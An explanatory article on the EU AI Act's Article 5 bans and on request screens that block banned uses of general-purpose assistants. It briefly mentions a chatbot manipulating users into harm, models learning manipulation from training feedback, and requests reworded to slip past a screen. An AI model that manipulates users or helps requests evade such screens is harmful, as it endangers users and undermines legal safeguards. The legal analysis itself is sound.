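# The EU AI Act's prohibited practices (Article 5) and the screening of user requests to block them

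## What Article 5 is and where a request screen fits

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates how companies may build and sell AI systems, but Article 5 bans certain practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and several uses of biometric data. Since 2 December 2026, it has also banned generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of real people.

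Some of these bans bring to mind purpose-built products, such as a system that scores welfare claimants or a tool that collects images of faces from the web. A general-purpose assistant, meaning a chatbot or agent that accepts requests of any kind, is harder to classify. Its maker does not sell it for social scoring, but a landlord can paste in a list of tenants and ask for a score. Some companies that run such assistants therefore use a request screen, which checks each request before the model receives it and returns a fixed refusal when the request seems to ask for a banned practice.

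### The top tier of risk

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out. Systems with minimal or no risk carry no obligations, though their makers may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. Systems in the next tier carry transparency duties, such as labelling deep fakes. The third tier is high-risk systems, which include CV-sorting software and exam scoring, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. A company may sell a high-risk system once it has met the Act's requirements on matters such as data governance and human oversight. Article 5 is the top tier, and meeting those requirements does not make a system in this tier legal to sell. For example, a company may not sell a banned social scoring system even if it has documented the system thoroughly and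 put a human in charge of it.

Some of the bans have exceptions. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition for a few listed purposes if national law allows it and, except in urgent cases, a judge or independent authority has approved it beforehand. Most systems allowed under an exception are classed as high-risk, so they must meet documentation requirements.

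Unlike the older bans on supply, the bans added in 2026 make the quality of a provider's safeguards part of the legal test. If a company does not intend its image generator to produce the banned material, supplying the generator is unlawful only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that Article 5 targets practices, not technologies. In one of the Commission's examples, police who scan football fans' faces for signs of aggression are using AI in a way that is high-risk but not banned. An employer who used the same software on staff would break Article 5, unless it was for medical or safety reasons. Each ban also has several conditions, which the German regulator's guide, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, describes as cumulative, so a system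 that meets all but one of them is not prohibited. This makes screening difficult, because a single message to a chatbot seldom reveals whether every condition is met.

### The terms in Article 3

The bans depend on a few definitions in Article 3. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them in a marked-up text of the whole Act.

An AI system is a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, whether predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may or may not adapt after deployment. A general-purpose AI model is a trained network that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as a component of another system. Article 5 refers to systems, so the assessment should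 cover the finished assistant, including the model, its interface and any filters the company has added.

A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on another company's model and offers it under its own brand is the provider of that chatbot. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission takes "authority" to mean responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used, so when an employee types a request at work, the deployer is normally the employer. One company can be both provider and deployer of the same system.

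Article 5 attaches to three kinds of act:

- **Placing on the market** is the first supply of a system on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. Free supply counts, and the Commission also counts access through the cloud or through an API, the interface by which one program calls another.
- **Putting into service** is the supply of a system to a deployer for first use, or its first use by the company that made it, in either case for its intended purpose. That purpose is whatever the provider has stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.
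- **Use** has no definition in the Act. The Commission reads it broadly, as any use after supply, including use as part of a larger system and including misuse, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

Because "use" is a broad term, an employer who infers the emotions of staff with a bought-in system breaks the ban even if the provider's terms of use forbade it. The wording varies from ban to ban. The ban on live facial recognition by police covers only use, and four others cover putting a system into service only when this is done "for this specific purpose", a phrase that fits a dedicated product better than an assistant with no single purpose. The European Commission nonetheless holds that the prohibitions apply to general-purpose systems too. It also expects providers to keep complying after launch, throughout a system's life.

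### Who and what the Act reaches

The Act also applies to companies based outside the EU. It covers any provider that places a system on the Union market, and it covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output in the Union. For example, a recruiter in Singapore who has an assistant rank candidates for an office in Lyon is within the Act's scope. A screen that checked only users with European internet addresses would miss the recruiter's request.

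Article 2 also contains several exclusions. One exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the obligations of deployers. Under the European Commission's narrow reading, freelancers and journalists at work do not qualify, and criminal activity never counts as purely personal, even when nobody makes money from it. The exclusion does not cover providers, so a company whose chatbot serves only private individuals must still comply with Article 5.

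The Act does not cover systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing done before a system reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a conflict between this second exclusion and the Commission's view that in-house development and deployment count as "putting into service". The conflict comes partly from the Act itself, because the definition in Article 3 mentions supply for a company's own use. It is still unclear when an internal prototype becomes a tool in service, and a company whose staff use an unreleased assistant for their daily work is close to that line.

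The Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore covers a system that a company sells both to an intelligence agency and to ordinary police forces.

The Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, have transparency duties or fall under Article 5.

### Dates

The original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, including to systems that were already on the market. The rules on fines and supervision followed on 2 August 2025. For the six months in between, there was no authority to monitor compliance, but in the European Commission's view the bans already bound companies, and people affected could seek an injunction in a national court.

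The Act next changed on 27 July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But it kept all eight bans in Article 5 unchanged and added two more, points (ba) and (bb), which have applied since 2 December 2026.

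Published counts of the prohibitions differ as a result. Article 5(1) now has ten lettered points. The European Commission counts nine prohibited practices because it treats the two new points as one. Material from before the Omnibus, such as the Bundesnetzagentur's guide, lists eight.

### The standing of the Commission guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how the prohibitions work in practice. On 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, it published a draft whose content it had approved. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) explains that the guidelines would be formally adopted once all the language versions were ready, and would apply only from then. That happened in July 2025; the Bundesnetzagentur gives 29 July as the date from which they were available in every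 official language.

The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that they are not binding, calls its examples "merely indicative", and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company could follow the guidelines exactly and still lose in court, and departing from them does not in itself break the law.

The Commission's guidelines still matter. The Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that enforce the Act, and Article 99 requires member states to take its guidelines into account in their rules on penalties. There was also little else to consult at first, since the Future of Privacy Forum found in early 2026 that no authority had yet announced any action under Article 5. The 2025 guidelines cover only the eight original bans. The legislators explain what they meant by the two new bans in the recitals of the Omnibus (the explanatory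 paragraphs that precede its articles).

### The path of one request

A manager might upload stills from a video call to an AI assistant and ask it to rank the team by how bored they look. That would require inferring employees' emotions from their faces, which Article 5 bans in the workplace. Without a screen, the message and images would go straight to the main model, which writes the answers.

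With a screen in place, the request goes first to a classifier, a program or model whose only job is to assign the request a label or a score. It takes as input the text of the message and, in some designs, the attachments and the earlier conversation. The company's screening rules set out, through written definitions and examples, what to block, what to pass and what to send for review. Ordinary software then acts on the label. If the label is "pass", the main model receives the request and answers as usual, and the user has no reason to notice the check. If the label is "block", the main model never receives the request, and the user gets a templated refusal that someone at the company wrote in advance.

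The classifier can err in either direction. A novelist who wants a scene about such a manager, or a lawyer who wants to know whether the ranking would be legal, will use much the same words as the manager did. Blocking either request would be a wrong refusal. The opposite error is a missed request, which may happen when a manager uploads the same stills but asks indirectly, for example by asking which of these people need a coffee.

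A request screen checks only the input to the main model. The model's trained refusals and the filters that check its answers come later, and a company can use them with or without a screen. In the terms of Article 5, the screen is part of the system that the provider supplies, while the use it blocks is often by a deployer.

No article of the AI Act names request screening. The closest mention is in recital 12 of the Omnibus, which lists measures that could stop a system from generating the material covered by the two new bans. The list includes "runtime prompt guardrails" and "content classification and filtering mechanisms", along with data cleaning, refusal training and several others. A recital explains a law but imposes no duties of its own, and this one presents the measures as options. A provider could meet the test for the new bans without a request screen, or install one and still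 fail if its system kept generating the banned images.

Article 5's eight older bans do not require providers to build in safeguards, but the European Commission expects them, in its guidelines, to take "effective and verifiable" measures against misuse they can reasonably foresee, as far as this is feasible and proportionate. For a chatbot that might manipulate its users, the Commission suggests safe design, technical safeguards and restrictions on use. It does not specify how to build these, so a company that puts a classifier in front of its model, with a refusal written in advance, has chosen that method itself.

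## What the eight original prohibitions cover

The prohibitions in points (a) to (g) apply only when someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Point (h) covers only use. The remaining conditions differ between prohibitions, and a practice must meet every condition of a prohibition to fall under it.

The European Commission says the bans should be read narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines, but it does not do this consistently. In the ban on emotion recognition, for instance, it reads "workplace" and "emotions" broadly and the medical and safety exception narrowly, which widens the ban.

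### (a) Harmful manipulation

Point (a) applies to an AI system when:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- those techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
- that decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

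A plausible causal link must run from the technique, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm.

Any one of the three kinds of technique is enough. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques often exploit a cognitive bias or a personal weakness, and they can count even when the person notices the attempt but cannot resist it. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam uses a deceptive technique. The European Commission would not normally treat a chatbot's unintended false statements (hallucinations) as deception, especially if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

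The words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to intend the distortion. In one of the European Commission's examples, a provider builds a well-being chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if some users can be expected to follow that advice and come to serious harm, such as a heart attack, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions. The objective can also originate in the system itself, since a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that happens to reward them. Authorities should assess how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, a test that comes from consumer law. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they may assess its effect on the particular individual instead.

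Many cases will depend on the meaning of "significant harm", which the Act does not define. The European Commission takes it to mean a significant adverse effect on someone's physical or psychological health or on their financial or economic interests. It would consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. Small harms can add up to a significant one. Injuries that seriously affect health count, but bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking meets the first condition but is outside the ban, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it. The harm must also be reasonably foreseeable, so a provider does not break the ban merely because a user becomes depressed over events in their private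 life that the provider could not have known about.

Academic critics have found this ban too narrow and badly worded. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that it covers manipulation only when it is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful, and so misses chatbot answers that are accurate but leave the user with a misleading impression. The European Commission's reading conflicts with this on the first two points, because it does not require intent and treats subliminal techniques as only one of three types covered. The Commission also cites a consumer-law judgment in which the Court of Justice held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way, so accurate chatbot answers are not automatically outside the ban.

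The criticism of the harm threshold is harder to answer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which deals with chatbots built on large language models, predicts that significant harm will be difficult to prove, even though the Act's recitals allow for harm that accumulates over time. The European Commission accepts that psychological harm is difficult to measure and may not show at first, but offers only case-by-case assessment. EU consumer law on unfair commercial practices fills part of the gap because it has no threshold of significant harm, but it protects only consumers dealing with traders.

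A third objection concerns the word "purposefully". According to *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), it brings *mens rea*, the guilty mind of criminal law, into the regulation of a statistical system. The paper acknowledges that the Act partly recognises the problem, since it does not require the provider or deployer to intend significant harm. The European Commission goes further and treats any technique as purposeful if it "objectively" aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, whether or not a human planned it. But it also says "merely incidental" manipulation is not purposeful if the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures. Oddly, the same chatbot behaviour could then be purposeful or incidental depending on how careful its maker had been.

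### (b) Exploiting vulnerable people

Point (b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. As in point (a), the system must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. But point (b) does not require a particular technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission assumes that people in these groups are already less able to make one.

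The three grounds are a closed list. A "specific social or economic situation" includes extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and the European Commission would add temporary states such as unemployment, heavy debt or being a migrant. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploited adults' loneliness would have to meet the conditions of point (a) to be prohibited.

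The European Commission's examples of banned systems include an AI toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another example is a system that targets people in financial trouble in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans and similar products. The ban does not cover an advertiser that selects people by phone model, city size and how often they travel. These facts may be related to income, but they do not single out people in a specific social or economic situation.

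Significant harm means the same as in point (a), but the threshold is easier to meet. The European Commission considers that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children and other vulnerable groups, and recommends caution when the facts are uncertain.

A system that accidentally disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically count as exploiting them. That changes if the provider or deployer knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause significant harm, and does nothing to correct it. Where points (a) and (b) both seem to apply, the European Commission looks at which aspect dominates. Manipulation that would work on anyone falls under point (a), while manipulation aimed at one of the listed groups falls under point (b).

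### (c) Social scoring

Social scoring is banned in public and private hands alike, but only if:

- the system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time;
- it does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal or personality characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted; and
- the score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

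The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The European Commission reads "a certain period of time" as excluding a one-off rating based on a single, very specific context. The score need not be the only reason for the treatment, but it must play a sufficiently important part. One organisation may produce the score and another act on it. Treatment can be "unfavourable" without causing actual damage, as when an agency picks someone out for an extra inspection. Rewarding some people can also count, since it leaves everyone else worse off by comparison.

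Two insurance examples show how the unrelated-context test works. In the first, a life insurer obtains data on customers' spending from a bank, and an AI system uses it to recommend higher premiums or a refusal. The European Commission considers this prohibited because the spending data has nothing to do with eligibility for life insurance. In the second, a car insurer uses a device in the vehicle to detect speeding and raises the driver's premium. The ban does not cover this if the increase is proportionate to the risk.

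The other test is whether the treatment is out of proportion to the behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of a municipality that scores its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from people who returned library books late, put rubbish out on the wrong day or did too little volunteering. A scheme that meets either test is prohibited, so one with excessive penalties would be banned even if it used only relevant data.

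Ordinary credit scoring, fraud detection and staff evaluation can remain lawful. Recital 31 protects evaluations made for a specific purpose in line with EU and national law, and some sectoral laws specify which data is relevant. The EU's consumer credit rules, for example, bar lenders from taking information from social networks. Where no such law applies, deciding whether data comes from a related context requires judgement. The European Commission accepts that officials may use data on how people behaved in a refugee camp in decisions about their resettlement or employment, although the link between conduct in a camp and fitness for a job is not obvious. If an authority investigates, the provider and the deployer must show that the scoring is justified.

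### (d) Predicting crime from a profile

This ban covers systems that assess or predict the risk that a natural person will commit a criminal offence, based solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling, a term from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life. Characteristics listed in the recitals include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

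A police force could try to get around the word "solely" by adding one token fact to a profile and claiming that the prediction no longer rests on the profile alone. The European Commission therefore requires any further element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban expressly exempts AI systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

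The ban covers a police force that uses AI to predict who will commit terrorist offences from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. In the European Commission's contrasting example, which falls outside the ban, police already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they found them discussing the purchase of weapons on the dark web. An AI system then supports this fact-based investigation by combining crime-location data with number-plate records of the suspects' vehicles.

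Some permitted examples are closer to what the ban prohibits. A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial may use a risk tool trained on criminal histories, age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. Several of those inputs resemble the traits that the ban is concerned with. The tool is still permitted because the judge is assessing a person who already faces a serious charge, and uses it only for assistance.

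The ban does not cover predictions about places, such as where burglaries are likely. However, the European Commission regards a system as making a prediction about a person once it feeds a neighbourhood's risk score into a resident's profile. The ban also generally excludes predictions about companies and about administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. It applies to private firms when they work for the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes, as banks do under money-laundering law. It does not apply to a business that profiles customers to protect its own finances, without setting out to predict a specific crime.

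### (e) Untargeted scraping of facial images

Point (e) applies when an AI system builds or adds to a database for facial recognition by scraping pictures of faces, in an untargeted way, from CCTV footage or the internet. Scraping is the automatic extraction of data from websites or other sources. All the elements of point (e) must be present, so the ban does not cover scraped voice recordings or scraping without AI.

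The European Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible, without targeting any particular person. Searching the web for one wanted criminal, or for a defined group of trafficking victims, is targeted and therefore allowed. A company cannot get round the ban by collecting pictures of one group after another until it has everybody. The ban also applies when the company respects websites' opt-out signals or when people posted the pictures themselves.

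The typical banned case is a company that collects photographs from social media, converts each face into a mathematical representation and lets clients upload a picture to find a match. The ban does not cover a developer that harvests large numbers of faces to train a model that generates images of fictitious people, because the model does not recognise real people.

The European Commission's treatment of training data is not entirely consistent. It says it is enough that a database can be used for facial recognition, but also that databases used only to train or test models are outside the ban if nobody is identified. A large, well-indexed set of training images might fit both descriptions. The Commission also considers that data protection law provides no legal basis for scraping faces indiscriminately to build a recognition database, with or without AI.

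### (f) Inferring emotions at work and in education

Point (f) covers an AI system that infers a person's emotions in the workplace or in an educational institution, unless its use is intended for medical or safety reasons. Whether the system must also use biometric data is disputed.

The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly and includes intentions. Calling anger an "angry attitude" does not take it outside the definition. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a system that warns a tired lorry driver is not inferring one. Observing an expression is not inferring an emotion either. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but a system that concludes that an employee is unhappy because they are not smiling has inferred an emotion.

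"Workplace" covers job applicants, trainees and volunteers as well as employees, and it includes virtual spaces. The education part of the ban covers schools, universities and vocational training, including applicants for admission. The ban depends on whose emotions the system infers. It covers a call centre that uses voice recognition to track anger in its staff, but not one that tracks anger in its customers, for example to help staff cope with difficult calls. Someone may choose to learn a language with an app that recognises emotions, but a school may not require its students to use that app.

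The European Commission allows some emotion recognition for training, including role-play for student actors and teachers, as long as the results cannot affect their assessment. In a workplace, the results must also be kept from human resources staff and must not affect the employment relationship.

The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. Therapeutic use means using medical devices that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. An employer cannot rely on the exception to detect burnout or monitor general stress, even with good intentions. "Safety" refers to life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. The European Commission would let an employer measure stress or poor concentration in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but the employer could not reuse the data to judge their performance. The Commission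 would also allow an aid that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions.

### Whether point (f) covers written text

The dispute starts from a difference in wording, visible in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act. Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data is personal data produced by specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Point (f) refers instead to "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person", without using the defined term or mentioning biometric data.

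Suppose a manager pastes a month of team messages into a general-purpose assistant and asks which employees sound resentful. Read literally, point (f) covers this, because the system infers emotions, the people are at work, and the purpose is neither medical nor related to safety. If the definition of an emotion recognition system in Article 3(39) applies, point (f) does not cover it, because that definition requires biometric data and the assistant has only text.

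The European Commission takes the second view. It reasons that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's high-risk classification and transparency duty for emotion recognition, both of which depend on biometric data, so its guidelines place sentiment analysis of written text outside the ban. Their example is a system that determines the style or tone of an article, but they exclude all inference of emotions that does not rely on biometric data. Keystrokes do count as biometric data, because the way a person types is a behavioural characteristic. An employer could therefore analyse an employee's writing for signs of anger, but not their typing rhythm.

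*Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) notes that the Court of Justice could still decide otherwise. It criticises the Act for treating two systems differently depending on whether they analyse a face or a sentence, even when both perform the same gatekeeping based on people's mental states. The paper calls this gap "functional, not absolute", because other provisions may still apply to the system that reads text. It proposes keeping the bans on particular uses and adding duties for anyone who attributes mental states to people, whatever the source of the data.

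The drafting history partly supports the Commission. In 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would also have banned emotion recognition in policing and border management. *EU law and emotion data* (2023), which analysed that version, treated the ban as applying to emotion recognition systems as the draft defined them, which meant systems using "biometric and biometric-based data". Biometric-based data was a wide category, but the examples in the recitals were facial expressions, movements, pulse and voice, and did not include written words.

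The ban's purpose, however, supports applying it to text as well. Recital 44 justifies the ban by the weak scientific basis of emotion inference and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. An employee whose employer searches their messages for signs of disloyalty is in the same weak position as one whose face is on camera. People also express emotions in writing differently across cultures and situations, and the recital cites such variation as one reason to doubt these systems.

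Researchers are already relying on the narrower reading. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) notes that most of its experiments use only text and that point (f) "does not categorically cover" them. It still recommends telling people when a system monitors them in emotionally sensitive settings, and having a human review high-stakes predictions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* likewise distinguishes a chatbot that recognises its user's emotions from the emotion recognition that Article 3 defines. A company whose screen allows requests for sentiment analysis of staff messages would be following the Commission's guidance, but it could not treat the question as settled.

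### (g) Sensitive traits from biometric data

The first draft of the Act, from 2021, required users of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) questioned what this added, because data protection law already required users to inform people when such a system processed their personal data. It also judged the provisions insufficient for the risks, including a return to judging character from facial structure. Points (f) and (g) of the final Act go further by banning some uses of each type of system.

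Point (g) requires all of the following:

- a biometric categorisation system, meaning one that assigns people to categories on the basis of their biometric data;
- categorisation of people individually, and not just of a group as a whole; and
- the aim of working out their race, sexual orientation, sex life, political views, membership of a trade union, or religious or philosophical beliefs.

The ban covers only the listed traits, so sorting people by age or eye colour does not break it. It also depends on what the trait is inferred from. The European Commission excludes categorisation by clothing or accessories, such as headscarves and crosses, and by activity on social media. The ban would therefore cover guessing a person's religion from their face, but not from a cross on their necklace. An AI model that receives a photograph could use both clues, and the user and the provider might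 not be able to tell which one produced the answer.

The ban covers, for example, a system that analyses photos people have uploaded to a social media platform, assigns each person a presumed political orientation and sends them matching political messages. The European Commission also includes systems that "claim" to deduce race from a voice or religion from a face, which suggests that a system can be banned even if it doesn't work.

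Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets is exempt. A developer may label images by ethnic group to check that a recruitment tool does not disadvantage any group, and police may sort suspected child abuse images by features such as hair colour or scars to help identify victims. The definition of biometric categorisation separately excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The European Commission gives the example of an online marketplace filter that shows shoppers how a product would look on them.

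### (h) Live biometric identification by police

The last of the eight bans concerns the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Live facial recognition is the best-known form, but systems that recognise people by their voice or gait can count as well. Every term in the ban is a separate condition:

- **Remote biometric identification** means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Someone who steps up to a scanner to enter a building is actively involved. Someone who merely walks past a sign about cameras is not.
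- **Real-time** means without significant delay. Scanning visitors as they enter a concert is real-time identification, but searching the recording afterwards for the person who caused an incident is not. The European Commission regards a delay as significant at least once the person is likely to have left the place.
- **Publicly accessible spaces** are physical places open to an undetermined number of people, even if they are privately owned or charge for entry. Shops and stadiums qualify. Websites, prisons, border control areas and offices that require a badge generally do not.
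- **Law enforcement** covers the police and anyone acting on their behalf.

The European Commission illustrates the last condition with a shopping mall that uses live facial recognition to find shoplifters. Point (h) does not apply if the mall does this on its own behalf, but the practice is banned if the police have entrusted the mall with the task, because shoplifting is not among the exceptions.

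Police may use such systems only where strictly necessary for one of three objectives. The first is to search for missing persons and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to locate or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II of the Act, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The use remains prohibited, even after a terrorist attack, unless a national law authorises it.

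These limits apply even to a well-defined search. In one of the European Commission's examples, police use live recognition to look for a suspected burglar in one neighbourhood over a single weekend, with pictures based on witnesses' descriptions. This is unlawful because burglary is not in Annex II. After a deadly attack on a Christmas market, however, police could use live recognition at nearby stations to track the fleeing attacker.

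The police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they may start using it without prior authorisation, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

### Practices that escape a ban

For five of the eight bans, the high-risk tier takes in many of the practices that fall just outside.

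| Ban | Practices outside it that are high-risk |
|---|---|
| (c) Social scoring | Credit scoring, risk assessment for health and life insurance, and decisions on entitlement to essential public benefits |
| (d) Crime prediction | Assessments of the risk of offending, made by or for law enforcement authorities, that do not rest solely on profiling |
| (f) Emotion recognition | Emotion recognition from biometric data outside work and education, or for medical or safety reasons |
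| (g) Biometric categorisation | Categorisation by other sensitive or protected characteristics |
| (h) Live identification | The supply of such systems, their authorised use by police, and the searching of recordings after the event |

The guidelines identify no such counterpart for points (a), (b) and (e). Manipulation that causes less than significant harm does not make a chatbot high-risk, and the provider's obligations come mainly from consumer and data protection law. Systems that infer emotions from text also fall outside the high-risk category for emotion recognition, which covers only systems that use biometric data. They may still be high-risk on another ground, for example if an employer uses them to select or manage staff.

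The Act exempts some systems used in listed areas from the high-risk tier, but the European Commission stresses that Article 5 still applies to them. For practices outside the bans, the high-risk tier will offer limited protection until its postponed requirements take effect, but other laws already apply. For example, point (h) does not cover a supermarket that uses live facial recognition on its own behalf to look for shoplifters. The Dutch data protection authority still formally warned a supermarket that did this, because it had neither its customers' explicit consent nor another legal basis.

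## The 2026 bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material

Points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5 now deal specifically with sexual images, which none of the prohibitions that took effect in February 2025 did. They were added after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025, and users began making sexualised deepfakes of women and girls and sharing them on X (Seck and Maier, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, 2026).

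Regulators soon opened investigations into X under data protection law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Seck and Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe point out that the Digital Services Act covers only platforms and search engines. It could apply to Grok as part of X, but not to a stand-alone "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude. The AI Act required labels on deepfakes, but labelling does not prevent people from making them.

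The Digital Omnibus was already before the legislators, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed adding a ban to it. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that a coalition of 57 members of Parliament pressed for the ban, which became part of a political deal on 11 March 2026. The Council adopted its negotiating position two days later, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45 (Fudan University, *The EU AI Act's First Revision*, 2026). They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the final package in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

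Some supporters of stronger AI rules disliked how the bans were added. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch calls the harms "real and severe" in *The AI Omnibus*, but objects that lawmakers put new prohibitions into a file presented as technical simplification, although the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices.

### What the two points cover

In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, point (ba) applies to an AI system when:

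- it generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material;
- the material depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities; and
- the person has not given valid consent.

Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts among the intimate parts. "Realistic" refers to the person, not the setting, so a believable nude of a real politician on the surface of Mars would count, even if the body does not match the politician's own. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban.

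The person must also be identifiable, as data protection law defines the term. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, lists a face, a name, a location and an online identifier among the details that could identify someone. A typed request that names a classmate could therefore meet this requirement without a photograph. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate whom Soares interviewed, thinks the requirement sets a considerably higher threshold for protecting victims.

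The ban leaves out many degrading images. It does not cover partly nude images that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so Seck and Maier expected it to miss many of the Grok images, such as those of women in bikinis. Soares cites researcher Silvia Semenzin's example of generated pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some of those women may experience as a serious violation of privacy. A company may still block requests for such images, but it should not tell users that point (ba) is the reason.

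Point (ba) probably does not cover written text either. A sexual story about a real person is neither an image nor a recording, and the recital explains realism in terms of face, voice and body. The words "or similar material" leave some room for argument. Point (ba) clearly covers sexual audio in a real person's cloned voice.

Under paragraph 1b, changing the background or contrast of an existing nude photograph is not "manipulating" it for the purposes of point (ba), because the edit neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. Removing one more piece of clothing counts as manipulation, even if the original was already explicit.

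Point (bb) bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. The recitals include wholly synthetic material, so the material need not involve a real child. Unlike point (ba), point (bb) has no exception for consent. Its only exception is for cases where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which matters mainly to investigators and testers.

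### One test for providers and another for deployers

Many general image generators could produce this material for a determined user. Paragraph 1a sets separate tests for supply and use, which keeps the bans from covering all of these generators.

A provider breaks the ban if producing the material is the system's intended purpose. If it is not, supplying the system is still unlawful when two things are true:

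- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

A chatbot with no image or audio tool does not meet the first condition, so it needs no safeguards under this test. An assistant that edits uploaded photographs of people probably meets that condition. The Act does not define "reproducible", but the word suggests that a single unusual result is not enough. The second route also matters for nudification apps marketed as photo editors. Their makers might deny any forbidden purpose, but an authority could still look at what the apps' functions predictably produce.

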